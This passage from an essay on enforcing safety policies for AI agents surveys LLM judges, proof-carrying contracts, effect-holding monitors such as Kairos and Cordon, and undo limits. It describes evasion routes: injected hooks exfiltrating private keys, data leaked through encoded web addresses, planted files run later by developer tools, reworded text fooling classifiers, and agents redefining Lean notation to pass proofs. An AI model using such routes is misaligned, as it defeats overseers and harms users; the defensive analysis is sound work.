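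Wu and colleagues then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave their judge a short report of what had happened. With the report, the judge blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe tasks. Without it, the judge blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. Asking a model to predict the effects did not reduce that figure. The judge improved because it received different information, as one would expect from Ray's result.

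Even this report covers only what happens during the trial. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool could detect the isolated copy or delay the damage. Their system also leaves file edits to other checks, so it would observe the effect of harmful code only when a later command ran it. If the assistant writes a faulty script that an engineer runs next month on another machine, the trial won't show the harm.

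Willison raises a related doubt about auto mode. An agent might follow a software package's instructions to download some files with a second package before running the tests, and that second package could steal data. The command to fetch the second package would look like ordinary preparation for the tests.

One of Anthropic's studies comes closer to measuring harm. Anthropic used a model to grade the damage in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer who turns auto mode off for work on live infrastructure. If many people do that, the manual sessions contain riskier work. Grading a session would also tend to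 miss damage that appears only after the session ends.

### When to rely on a judge

Judges are the only checks discussed so far that consider what a text means. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. A fixed rule could have banned that role, but it would also have blocked employees who needed it. A judge might also catch the reversed date comparison in the archiving script, which passed every label check. Judges can be useful even though undecidability rules out a perfect guard.

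The argument against relying on judges is strongest where somebody is trying to deceive them. Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, in tests by an outside firm. The models themselves seem to account for most of this result, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the classifier turned off. The firm had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, not against the classifier. Separately, the AI safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one attempt to succeed.

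Ray recommends exact rules wherever a policy can be checked exactly, with judges only for the rest. The company would therefore enforce its payment cap with a counter. A judge could still refuse a suspicious payment below the cap, but it could not approve one above the cap, even if something it read misled it. Vorwerck describes a similar arrangement at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, where engineers ban the most dangerous commands and let the classifier decide about others.

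Email is harder, because the company has no exact rule for which messages will lead a colleague to do something harmful. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode never to approve messages to other people, so a person has to review them. But people missed 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Human review may work better if the requests are rare. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of Claude's plans, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

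## Admitting only actions whose effects can be checked

The company needs judges because its assistant can put any text in an email or a script. For some tasks, the company could let the assistant take only actions whose effects a program can check. A supplier would then receive a form with an order number and a weekday filled in, rather than a letter. This restriction would give the company an exact guarantee again, which would hold for any agent, however capable or misled, and would not depend on error rates that an attacker can change.

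### A fixed list of actions

Bhattarai and Vu also limit what the model can propose to their monitor, using a "finite action calculus", a fixed list of action types with a type for each argument. The model chooses an action from the list and fills in the arguments, but never writes the call to the bank or the mail server.

How much this helps depends on the arguments each action takes. Suppose the assistant may change three settings in the deployment configuration, each with ten possible values. The company can test all 1,000 configurations before it gives the assistant access. It can't test every possible input if one of the arguments is a paragraph of text.

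Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* describes a commercial version. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose network controls let it reach only a gateway, which holds both the tools and the policy. In one example, a shop permits one refund per order, up to the purchase price, so it can calculate the most it could ever refund, whatever text an attacker injects. The post's sample policy is weaker. It allows any refund below 500 without checking the purchase price or counting refunds, so the policy alone would not stop the agent from refunding 499 repeatedly.

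Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells this gateway. In a footnote, Brooker adds the important condition that the tools must not have unexpected side effects. Brooker thinks cloud services mostly meet this condition already, because their designers assume that clients may be hostile.

### Checking requests instead of programs

McCann argues that this kind of design avoids Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for judging what programs do. In McCann's design, programs can compute anything but cannot directly affect the outside world. To send an email or change a database, a program has to output a "directive", structured data specifying the requested effect, its parameters, the requester and the requester's trust level. A single boundary reads each directive and either performs the effect or rejects it. It decides by looking up facts such as whether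 the requester has permission to use the mail server, without analysing the program.

This is correct but incomplete, and it explains why a payment cap is easy to enforce. However, a directive can carry a program or a letter as one of its parameters. "Write this text to this file" is a well-formed request whatever the text is. The boundary can look up whether the assistant may write to the repository, but it cannot in general determine whether the new script will delete customer records, because Rice's theorem applies to the script's behaviour just as it did to Amer and colleagues' delivery action.

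In one of McCann's examples, an agent has a database tool, a web browser and an email tool, and a filter checks its emails for sensitive information. The agent queries the database, encodes the result in a web address and opens that address, which sends the data out without an email. Under McCann's design, opening the address would require a directive, so the request could not bypass the boundary. But the boundary would block the request only if there were a rule against that address. If the boundary checked only whether the agent may browse the web, it would let the request through.

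The company could write such a rule by listing ten permitted addresses, but the browser would then lose most of its usefulness. McCann accepts that such a system enforces a bad policy exactly as written. The design provides complete mediation, and the policy can then be exact for requests whose parameters are numbers or choices from a list. For free text and code, the company has to restrict the text itself.

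### Lists that leave out safe programs

Pérez-Acle works out when such a restriction can succeed. Let *P* be the set of programs that the policy permits, and let *O* be the programs in *P* that the gatekeeper has an obligation to admit. A gatekeeper that admits the set *A* does its job if

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

According to the admission theorem, a gatekeeper that must always give a verdict can achieve this exactly when some decidable set *A* lies between *O* and *P*. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. The decidable case holds because a gatekeeper that always gives a verdict is a decision procedure for the set it admits, and a decision procedure for a suitable *A* can serve as a gatekeeper.

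If the company insists on admitting every harmless script, *O* equals *P*, so *A* must equal *P* too, and the earlier impossibility result applies again. The company can avoid this if it guarantees admission only to archiving scripts that follow a template with a cut-off date to fill in. Then *A* can be the set of scripts that match the template and have a cut-off at least a year in the past. Checking this takes a text comparison and some date arithmetic. Most harmless scripts fail the check, but the company hasn't promised to admit them.

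The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel works on this principle. Linux lets users load small extension programs into the kernel, where a faulty one could crash the whole machine. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some safe ones. A developer whose safe program is rejected has to rewrite it in a form the verifier can verify.

To measure how many compliant models a simple list rejects, Pérez-Acle generated every possible model of a certain kind with three, four and five states, which are small enough to classify exactly. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", the list admitted only models that did not contain the action. It admitted 71.9% of the 1,850 compliant models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. The compliant models it rejected contained the action but never reached it. For confidentiality, a list of models that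 never publish anything admitted 35.3% of the compliant models with three states and 10.9% of those with five. No list admitted a forbidden model.

Pérez-Acle points out that these losses occur because the lists are crude, not because of undecidability, since exact classification was possible throughout. A more careful set of checks loses much less. On all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, it reached a verdict on 98.2% for the forbidden action and was never wrong, but for confidentiality it settled only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification was known. The figures probably also overstate the loss to a company whose assistant can rewrite a rejected script, because the assistant needs only one acceptable way to do each job.

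### Proof-carrying code

A gatekeeper can admit a wider range of programs if the supplier has to provide the evidence. George Necula proposed this in 1997 under the name proof-carrying code. The recipient's safety policy and the program's text together determine a mathematical statement that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The supplier has to prove the statement and send the proof with the program. The recipient runs the program only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

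Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking one only requires confirming mechanically that each step follows from the rules of logic. The recipient therefore doesn't need to trust the supplier, who may be a stranger or a language model. The admitted programs are those that arrive with a valid proof, and they form what Pérez-Acle calls a confirmable set. This set always omits infinitely many safe programs, but that matters little if the programs people want have proofs.

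The archiving script with the reversed date comparison passed every label check, but a proof requirement would have stopped it. The company could demand a proof that, whatever the database contains, the script deletes only records more than a year old. The reversed comparison makes that statement false, so no valid proof exists. The company would first have to write the requirement in formal terms and describe exactly how the database carries out a deletion.

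### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to each tool call an agent makes. In its running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The agent runs inside an "Airlock", a sandbox that holds the passport and payment credentials and provides the agent's only access to the outside world.

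The system has five parts:

1. The contract defines a state, which here contains the money committed, the bookings and the disclosures so far. It also sets out the clauses that must hold at every moment, the tools the agent may use, and which parts of the state the agent can see.
2. Each tool has an effect model, a formal description of everything a call may do to the state. Written D(*i*, *s*, *s*′), it holds if a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* could lead to state *s*′ at any time before the call ends. It has to include changes that other people and programs may make in the meantime.
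3. When the agent proposes a call, the Airlock derives an obligation, the statement that the agent must prove.
4. The agent, or a separate program working for it, writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.
5. The Airlock checks the proof. If it is valid, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and may try again.

Let C(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the clauses, and let *v* be what the agent can see. Leaving delays aside, the obligation is:

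for every *s* that fits *v* and satisfies C, the model D allows at least one *s*′, and C(*s*′) holds for every *s*′ it allows.

The agent has to cover every state it cannot rule out, because part of the state is hidden from it. D must allow at least one *s*′. Otherwise, a call for which the model has no outcome would pass without any guarantee, because the claim that every outcome satisfies the clauses would be trivially true.

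The Airlock always forms the obligation itself, because an agent that could supply the statement might choose something easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents did this by redefining notation in a Lean submission system. The state can also change while the agent looks for a proof, so the full obligation covers a stated number of the Airlock's own steps between the agent's last view of the state and the call.

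Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. They checked their proofs in Lean. They have not yet measured how often agents find the required proofs in time, or how many useful tasks they complete this way.

### The travel budget

The Airlock keeps a ledger to enforce the budget. It records the payee and a spending limit there before asking the payment provider to issue a payment instruction with that limit, such as a single-use virtual card. If the ledger already reserves *b* euros and the agent asks to commit up to *q* more, the obligation reduces to *b* + *q* ≤ 2,000.

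| Proposed commitment | Already reserved | Statement to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night, 900 euros | 0 | 900 ≤ 2,000 | Runs |
| Second night, 500 euros | 900 | 1,400 ≤ 2,000 | Runs |
| Third night, 500 euros | 1,400 | 1,900 ≤ 2,000 | Runs |
| Airport transfer, 150 euros | 1,900 | 2,050 ≤ 2,000 | No proof exists |

The order of the steps matters because a hotel may charge the card before the provider's reply reaches the Airlock. If the Airlock recorded only receipts, the agent could commit the same money twice in the meantime. For the same reason, the Airlock never removes an entry, even if a request times out. An 850-euro hotel charge on a 900-euro card therefore uses up 900 euros of the budget.

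For each payment instruction, the actual charge is at most the limit that the provider issued, which is at most the limit in the ledger. Adding these up gives

actual charges ≤ total in the ledger ≤ 2,000.

The result still holds after the contract closes, because the ledger already covers any charges that arrive late.

Ciliberto and colleagues contrast this with a fixed rule that caps each night at 600 euros, which also protects the budget but would reject the first booking in the table. The comparison makes their system look somewhat better than it should, since a monitor with an ordinary counter would also allow the three bookings and refuse the transfer. A proof adds little for a budget, but proofs become useful when no simple program can compute the verdict. Ciliberto and colleagues show that, given the effect models and the agent's view, any safe rule admits only calls whose obligation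 is true. If no algorithm can decide the obligations, every safe rule that a program can decide must reject some call that an agent might be able to prove safe.

Another of their examples is an agent that runs computing jobs in the cloud, where costs keep rising even if the agent does nothing. A monitor can't block the passage of time, but it can keep enough money in reserve to cover shutting the jobs down. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the bill so far is 800, the jobs cost up to 30 euros a minute and a shutdown takes up to five minutes. The clause requires that the bill plus the cost of a shutdown stay within the budget, which holds here because 800 + 5 × 30 = 950. A call that would raise the rate to 50 euros a minute can't be proved to satisfy the clause, because 800 + 5 × 50 = 1,050.

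The Airlock applies a similar test before it waits. If the jobs run for one more minute, the bill could reach at most 980 euros, so the Airlock can wait. A minute later, the bill may be 830 euros, and waiting another minute could bring it to 1,010. The Airlock therefore shuts the jobs down at once, which keeps the final bill to at most 980 euros.

The hotel clause is less satisfying. The rating comes from a language model with a fixed prompt, which the two parties choose when they sign. The Airlock records the rating, so the agent can't keep asking until a bad hotel gets a better one. The Airlock enforces the contract perfectly, but the proof covers the recorded rating and not the hotel itself, which the model can misjudge. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to get a favourable rating.

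### From the contract to the world

The proof shows that the records obey the clauses. Ciliberto and colleagues list seven assumptions that connect this to what happens outside the computer.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets a false one through |
| The effect models cover everything that can happen during a call | The booking tool also charges a deposit that its model omits |
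| The Airlock's own steps start and keep the contract within its clauses | It waits too long before the deadline |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| The records describe the world correctly | The provider lets a hotel exceed the card's limit |
| The clauses are enough for what the parties want | The flight and the hotel are for different dates |
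| The agent can act only through checked calls | The agent has obtained the card number |

The last assumption, isolation, makes the effect models manageable. Without it, the model of each tool would have to include everything the agent might do by other means while the tool was running. If the agent could spend money directly, every model would include overspending, and no call would have a valid proof. With isolation, engineers have to study only the tools and the outside services, and their work remains valid when someone replaces the agent with a more capable one.

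Isolation requires complete mediation, and it also requires that the agent not influence a running tool through shared files or memory. Someone still has to find every route, and Son's first count shows how easy it is to miss one. A less obvious route is the agent's own language model. If a remote service runs the model, that service receives everything the agent reads, even when every tool call has a valid proof.

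An effect model can be wrong about even a simple tool. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool documented only as writing text to a file. Its code also sends the size of the text to a metrics service, which could reveal something about a confidential project. An effect model based on the documentation would omit this, and so would any proof based on that model.

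Adam and colleagues propose deriving a tool's effects from its code. An automatic analysis looks for every operation that touches files, the network or other programs, and summarises the tool's effects. The analysis alone can't determine which file the tool will write to, so it would have to assume the tool could write to any file and reject it. The developer wraps each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual file name at run time, and the analysis confirms that every operation is wrapped. A prototype found unprotected effects in a real tool server. The method requires the tool's code and assurance that the server runs that same code.

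Other effects depend on facts that nobody can establish with certainty, such as whether a document contains personal data. For these cases, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that uses probabilities in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. Before each call, the monitor computes the resulting state and an upper limit on the chance that this state breaks the policy. In their example, an agent tries to send an outside service some text based on two earlier messages, which a classifier rates as 45% and 25% likely to contain confidential information. Each message alone falls below a 50% threshold, but the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent and can reach 70% if they are not. The method does not assume independence, so it uses the 70% limit and blocks the call.

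This limit on the risk holds only if attackers can't affect how often the classifier is wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume they can't, but Ray's experiments with slightly reworded text suggest that this assumption is doubtful when an attacker writes the text.

### Modelling "send email"

Ciliberto and colleagues give a short effect model for sending a document *d* to a recipient *r*. The state includes a record of everything disclosed so far and to whom. During and after the call, this record either stays the same or gains the pair (*d*, *r*). If the clause requires every pair in the record to be on a list of permitted disclosures, the agent only has to prove that (*d*, *r*) is on that list. This works well for the passport, because the family wants to control who receives it.

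The same model would let the company's assistant email the third invoice to the colleague in accounts, who is allowed to see invoices. The model is accurate about disclosure and the clause holds, but the 700 euros still leave the account when the colleague pays the invoice. To protect a cap on the whole company's payments, the effect models would have to include what the colleague might do next.

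In this framework, the colleague's payments are outside changes, so the contract has the same limits as an ordinary monitor in Basin and colleagues' theory. It can protect the cap only under an assumption about when the colleague pays. The proofs include that assumption explicitly but are not evidence that it holds.

A complete model would also need other details. For example, an address may belong to a mailing list with two hundred members, the recipient's mail program may forward messages automatically, and another company's AI agent may read the message and act on it. Engineers can find out most of this for their own mail system, but little of it for a supplier's.

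### Modelling "merge code"

Merging code means adding a proposed change to the main version of a program. The merge directly changes only some text in the repository. In many companies, however, it immediately starts a build, which runs scripts from the repository, and a successful build may go straight to customers. An accurate effect model would have to describe what those scripts do, which passwords and permissions the build machine has, how the compiler translates the program, and what the finished program does with customers' data.

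Ciliberto and colleagues note that when a call's input contains code, the compiler and the system that runs the code must behave as the proof assumes. Thompson's altered compiler would break this assumption even though every line of the proof would still be correct.

Formal proofs are at least getting easier to produce. Ciliberto and colleagues point to language models that find them at scale, including one that developed a substantial proof that a compiler works correctly. This favours their approach, because an untrusted model can do the laborious work of finding the proof. Someone still has to decide what the program should do and describe the machines and people around it, and a mistake in either makes even a valid proof irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help here by drafting the clauses and looking for unwanted outcomes that the clauses permit, such as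 a flight and a hotel on different dates.

The company could instead choose a clause that is easy to model, such as "no merge without passing tests and an approved review". The Airlock can enforce this exactly. It guarantees that a review took place, but the reviewer may have missed the fault.

### Procedures that people certify

Businesses had a method for protecting their accounts long before anyone could attach a proof to a payment. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson formalized it as a security model in a paper comparing commercial and military security policies. Businesses care more about whether their records are correct than about secrecy, which was the main concern of military policies.

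In their model, users can change protected data only through approved procedures, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. People certify that each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another. A procedure that accepts outside input must either turn every possible input into valid data or reject it. Each procedure also logs enough for someone to reconstruct what happened. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

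The computer's part resembles Bhattarai and Vu's gate, since it only looks up whether a user, a procedure and some data belong together. Certification takes the place of the proof in a proof-carrying contract. A person examines each procedure once, whereas an agent under contract has to prove something about every call. Certification needs no formal effect model, so a company can start with the accountants it already has, but their judgement can be wrong.

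The model has one clear advantage in the case of the third invoice, because its rules apply to employees as well as software. Suppose every payment must go through a certified procedure that requires a matching purchase order and a record that the goods arrived, each entered by a different person. The procedure would reject a forged invoice that had neither, whether the assistant or the colleague submitted it. It could also count both their payments towards a single cap, or give the colleague a higher limit. The Airlock isolates the agent but doesn't restrict the colleague's own access to the bank.

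Splitting ordering, delivery confirmation and payment between several people protects the company only if a fraudster has to mislead more than one of them. An assistant that can do all three removes that protection. Using a separate assistant for each task might not restore it if all three are built on the same model, because one well-written document could mislead them all.

The model's requirement about outside input is too strong for code. An accountant can certify a payment procedure for every possible invoice, because an invoice has a few fields and the procedure can check each one. But nobody can certify that a merge procedure will produce a valid result for every program someone might submit. The procedure can run the tests and require approval from someone other than the author, and that person then has to judge the program.

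## Delaying effects and monitoring recipients

A reviewer who approves a merge must judge a program before it runs. The company can make that judgement easier by delaying the assistant's effects until more evidence is available. It can also extend its monitor to the machines that later run the assistant's code, so that less depends on the reviewer.

### Holding effects until more is known

*Kairos* starts from an action that looks the same whether or not it is part of an attack. While setting up a project, a coding agent reads a web guide that tells it to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone commits a change. Many genuine projects use hooks, so a monitor that has to decide immediately will either break genuine projects or let malicious hooks in.

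Kairos, the monitor in the paper, can also defer the decision. It shows the agent a copy of the project with the hook installed, while the real project stays unchanged. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send the developer's private key to an outside server. The policy blocks that request, and Kairos uses this evidence to discard the hook.

The agent runs in a virtual machine and can affect things outside it only through the project's files, the network and the user's terminal. The monitor therefore receives the same kinds of events whether the agent makes a tool call or runs a script it wrote. How Kairos can delay an effect depends on what the agent needs in order to continue.

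| Effect | What Kairos does with it | What the agent gets meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a project file | Stages the change in a separate copy | The changed copy |
| A request that changes something elsewhere, such as posting a message | Stalls it at the boundary | A stand-in reply |
| A request that fetches content | Decides before sending it | Nothing until the decision |

Kairos handles each effect as follows:

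1. If one of the operator's rules forbids the effect, Kairos refuses it.
2. Otherwise it checks where the values that steer the effect came from, such as a recipient's address or a command. It also checks whether the data may go to that destination. If the values come from trusted sources and the data is cleared, Kairos releases the effect.
3. If either check fails, it holds the effect. Whatever the agent does next may build on a change that never becomes real, so Kairos holds those later effects in the same group.
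4. It settles the group before anything that depends on a stand-in reply can leave the virtual machine, and at the latest when the task ends. The prototype can keep only one group open, so a further effect that needs holding also forces a decision.
5. A judge decides which held effects to release. This was a language model in the tests, but it could be a person. The judge reads the user's task, the log and the origin of each value.

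The judge cannot release anything that a rule forbids, and Kairos treats an unreadable answer from the judge as a refusal. After a refusal, Kairos discards the held changes. It must also notify the agent, because it cannot erase the agent's memory, which may still contain a stand-in reply reporting success.

Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives before the monitor has to decide. The malicious hook's behavior became visible because the agent's own commit ran it. If the hook had first run on the developer's commit the next day, Kairos would have had to decide without that evidence.

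The email about the third invoice is harder still. If the monitor held it, the assistant would receive a stand-in reply and carry on, but its later actions would not show whether the invoice was forged. The delay would help only if the company used the time to check the invoice, for example by phoning the supplier.

### How well holding works

The main test of Kairos used AgentDojo, with the 2025 model GPT-4.1 as both agent and judge. Progent, one of the defences in the comparison, limits tool calls with a policy that a language model derives from the task.

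| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL, with its policies on | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

A strict version of Kairos, which refused everything that the full version would have referred to the judge, completed only 42.7% of the tasks. It let through about as many attacks as the full version. The policy therefore provided most of the security, and the judge allowed the system to complete more tasks. When no attack was present, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the judge, and the judge wrongly refused only one of the rest.

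Holding effects reduced task completion more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to plan as it goes. Attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past a single held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

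A third benchmark, AutoDojo, lets an attacker rewrite each injection over six rounds. Kairos reduced attack success on this benchmark from 52.4% to 8.8%. The remaining attacks succeeded on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. An employee who tells the company assistant to "pay whatever this invoice says" would create the same weakness.

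These tests did not use the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter passed the simulated calls to Kairos's decision procedure. The paper acknowledges that none of the benchmarks includes an attack made of individually legitimate steps. The results are good evidence for combining a policy with a judge, but they barely test the hook case, which is the main reason for delaying effects.

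*Cordon* comes closer to testing that. It holds back the effects of a whole task, keeping file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which earlier results each change or message drew on. It checks them all together before making any permanent. In one case, a clean-up command deleted files only in a folder where the agent was allowed to work, but the total exceeded a limit, so Cordon discarded the deletions. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. The workflows were designed around risks that such a combined check can detect, so Cordon might stop a smaller share of other kinds of attack.

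### Undoing, compensating and neither

Once a monitor releases an effect, the company may be able to undo it, compensate for it or do neither. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a paper on database transactions, distinguishes "protected" actions, which a system can undo, from "real" ones, such as dispensing cash, which it cannot. Once a transaction is final, only another transaction can correct it. For example, a second payment can make up the difference when someone has been underpaid.

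Even a database write can't always be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the agent or its owner must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. If the assistant enters a wrong delivery address, the company can restore the old one, but this no longer undoes the mistake once a parcel has gone to the wrong house.

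Their experiments with a small database show that even the technical part of undoing an action can fail. The tool made each update final before it returned, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. Restoring saved copies of the old values worked as long as nobody had changed the same record in the meantime. In another test, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the other person's row. An undo procedure therefore has to remove the mistake while preserving later work.

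Undoing a payment usually requires compensation, such as a refund. A genuine supplier will probably refund an overpayment, perhaps minus a fee, but a thief will not. Whether the company can compensate for a payment therefore depends partly on who received it, and the company may have been wrong about who that was.

An email sent to an outsider cannot be undone or fully compensated for. Deleting the message does not erase what the reader has learned, although a prompt correction may prevent some of the harm. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes compensation as weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages and disclosures.

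*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles reversible and irreversible actions differently within one task. Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a car, then send a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole booking is settled. If the flight falls through, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email. In a test with 500 emails that should go out and 500 that should not, it sent only the valid ones. This depends on someone having correctly classified email as irreversible. The hotel also sees the reservation before it is cancelled, and may charge for it.

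Irreversible tools seem to be common. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a register of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and labelled 203 of them as having some effect. They classed 115 of these, more than half, as irreversible. The labels are drafts, and when one of the authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the register in only 75 cases. In most of the other cases, the reviewer rated recovery as harder than the register had.

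### Permission, effect and evidence

A monitor's log can show that the monitor permitted a payment without showing that the money moved. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse in software that controls an agent: whether the action was permitted, whether its effect occurred, and whether there is acceptable evidence of the effect. For any of the company's payments, the answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

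| Case | Did the monitor permit it? | Did money move? | Evidence available to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank pays and sends a receipt | Yes | Yes | The receipt |
| The bank pays, but its reply gets lost | Yes | Yes | None |
| The request never reaches the bank | Yes | No | None |
| The colleague pays the third invoice | It denied the assistant's call | Yes | None |

The monitor cannot distinguish a lost reply from a lost request, because in both cases it receives no response. If it retries through a second payment provider, it may pay the supplier twice, but if it does not retry, the bill may remain unpaid.

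Waghmare and Sufi measured this trade-off with scripted requests and simulated services, without a language model. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, a policy of always trying another service duplicated the effect in all 50 variants. A cautious policy recorded the outcome as unknown and stopped, so it duplicated nothing. When the request had timed out before anything happened, always trying another service safely completed all 50 variants, while the cautious policy completed none of them immediately.

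A report of success was also poor evidence that an action had happened only once. In 60 further trials, the controlling process was killed and restarted. Every trial eventually reported success, but 25 contained duplicate effects. Preventing duplicates required a lasting record on the company's side and a service that recognises a repeated request by its identifier. Even then, an agent can cause a second payment by requesting the same one under a new identifier.

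For a payment cap, the safe choice is to count an uncertain payment as spent, as the Airlock's ledger does. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* also keeps uncertain effects charged to the budget while the system recovers from a failure. If the company's monitor sends a 400-euro payment and receives no reply, it should leave only 600 euros available until the bank confirms that no payment took place.

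The assistant's statement that it has paid does not prove that it has. In *The Agent Access Model*, an article on Cloudflare's blog, Silverlock argues that records for enforcement cannot depend only on a model's account of what it did, because an attacker can influence that account. Independent logs also have gaps, since they cover only the activity that passes through the monitor. For the third invoice, the company's log includes the email, but the resulting payment appears only in the bank's records.

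### Files that other tools run later

If a monitor covers the agent but not the recipient, the agent can plant a file that takes effect later, outside the monitor's coverage. Commey tested 74 scripted attacks by a coding agent that was already under an attacker's control. In eight of them, the agent left a file in the project for one of the developer's tools to run or follow as instructions later.

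| Defence | Successes in all 74 attacks | Successes in the 8 planted-file attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 8 |
| A list of permitted tools and commands | 66 | 8 |
| The same list, plus a sandbox for commands | 56 | 8 |
| Commey's system | 2 | 0 |

The sandbox, which Commey modelled on those of commercial agents, let programs write in the project folder but not use the network. It did not stop any of the planted files, because it let programs write them and they did harm only when a developer's tool used them outside the sandbox. For some of the eight attacks, the test ran the file as a developer would. The others needed an interactive editor, so the test only checked that the harmful content was in a file the editor would read.

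Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, puts the agent in a sandbox where it cannot open project files, start programs or use the network. The agent has to send each request to a trusted program called the broker. The broker works out which file the request would actually reach, whatever name the agent used, and applies the policy to that file. Any program that the broker starts for the agent runs in a sandbox built from the same policy, so the monitor covers these recipients too.

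The developer's editor remains outside, so the broker controls what reaches it. The broker holds any write to a file it recognizes as one that other tools will execute or take instructions from, and shows a reviewer the file's real name. An approval covers only that request, works once and expires after ten minutes. In the planted-file tests, the system held five of the eight writes for review. It blocked the other three outright because they came from programs the agent had started, which cannot request approval.

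The reviewer in these attack tests never responded, so a held write counted as a failed attack. In practice, the protection depends on the reviewer refusing the write, and the people in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands. The two attacks that succeeded sent a disguised secret to a permitted destination, which is outside the system's stated guarantees.

The list of files to hold also has to be complete. Commey's rules name the kinds of file that common tools are known to run, and someone must add a rule whenever a new tool runs another kind. Such rules are not enough for files like the project's tests or build instructions, which run the next time a developer builds the software. An agent may have good reason to edit these files, so only a review of the change can show whether it is harmful.

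### How far a monitor can follow an artefact

The company could instead put a monitor where the artefact runs. For the archiving script with the reversed date comparison, the company could set the live customer database to accept deletions only from one server, where a monitor checks the date of every record before the script deletes it. The monitor would stop the script at its first attempt to delete a current record, even if every reviewer had missed the mistake.

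This again requires complete mediation, now around the database, because the script can run without the check if engineers can still log in directly from their own computers. The monitor also has to stay in place for as long as anyone may use the script, which could be years after the assistant's session ended. Delaying effects helps here too, because if the database keeps all the deletions pending until the script finishes, the company can cancel them together instead of being left with a half-finished job.

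The company also needs a rule about the effects. A rule such as "Delete only records more than a year old" is easy to check, but a program that calculates customers' bills might make only permitted database changes and still get the amounts wrong.

| Recipient | What the company can monitor | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Build server | Files, programs and connections used during the build | What the finished program does elsewhere |
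| Deployment tool | Changes to the company's own machines | Faults that no rule describes |
| Colleague in accounts | Payments made through the company's bank account | What the colleague believes, or tells others by phone |
| Supplier or customer | Usually only what the company sends and receives | Their staff, software and AI agents |

Build servers and deployment tools are the best candidates, because the company owns them and can decide what they may do. Restrictions can also follow data from one of the company's agents to another. In Silverlock's design, a new task that receives protected data starts under restrictions at least as strict as those on the source, unless an authorised step lowers them. This would preserve labels that are lost when an assistant passes text on in an ordinary message.

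The company can monitor the colleague's payment even though it cannot monitor how the colleague reads the email that led to it. If every payment has to pass one check, as in Clark and Wilson's model, a monitor can block that payment and enforce the company-wide cap.

This approach mostly does not work outside the company. A supplier may have a monitor, but that monitor enforces the supplier's policy. Even a tool the assistant calls directly may run on another organisation's server, which Silverlock treats as a separate boundary with its own access to other systems. The company can choose what to send to that server and can require certain behaviour by contract, but it cannot stop the server's next action.

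### Delay, review and lost work

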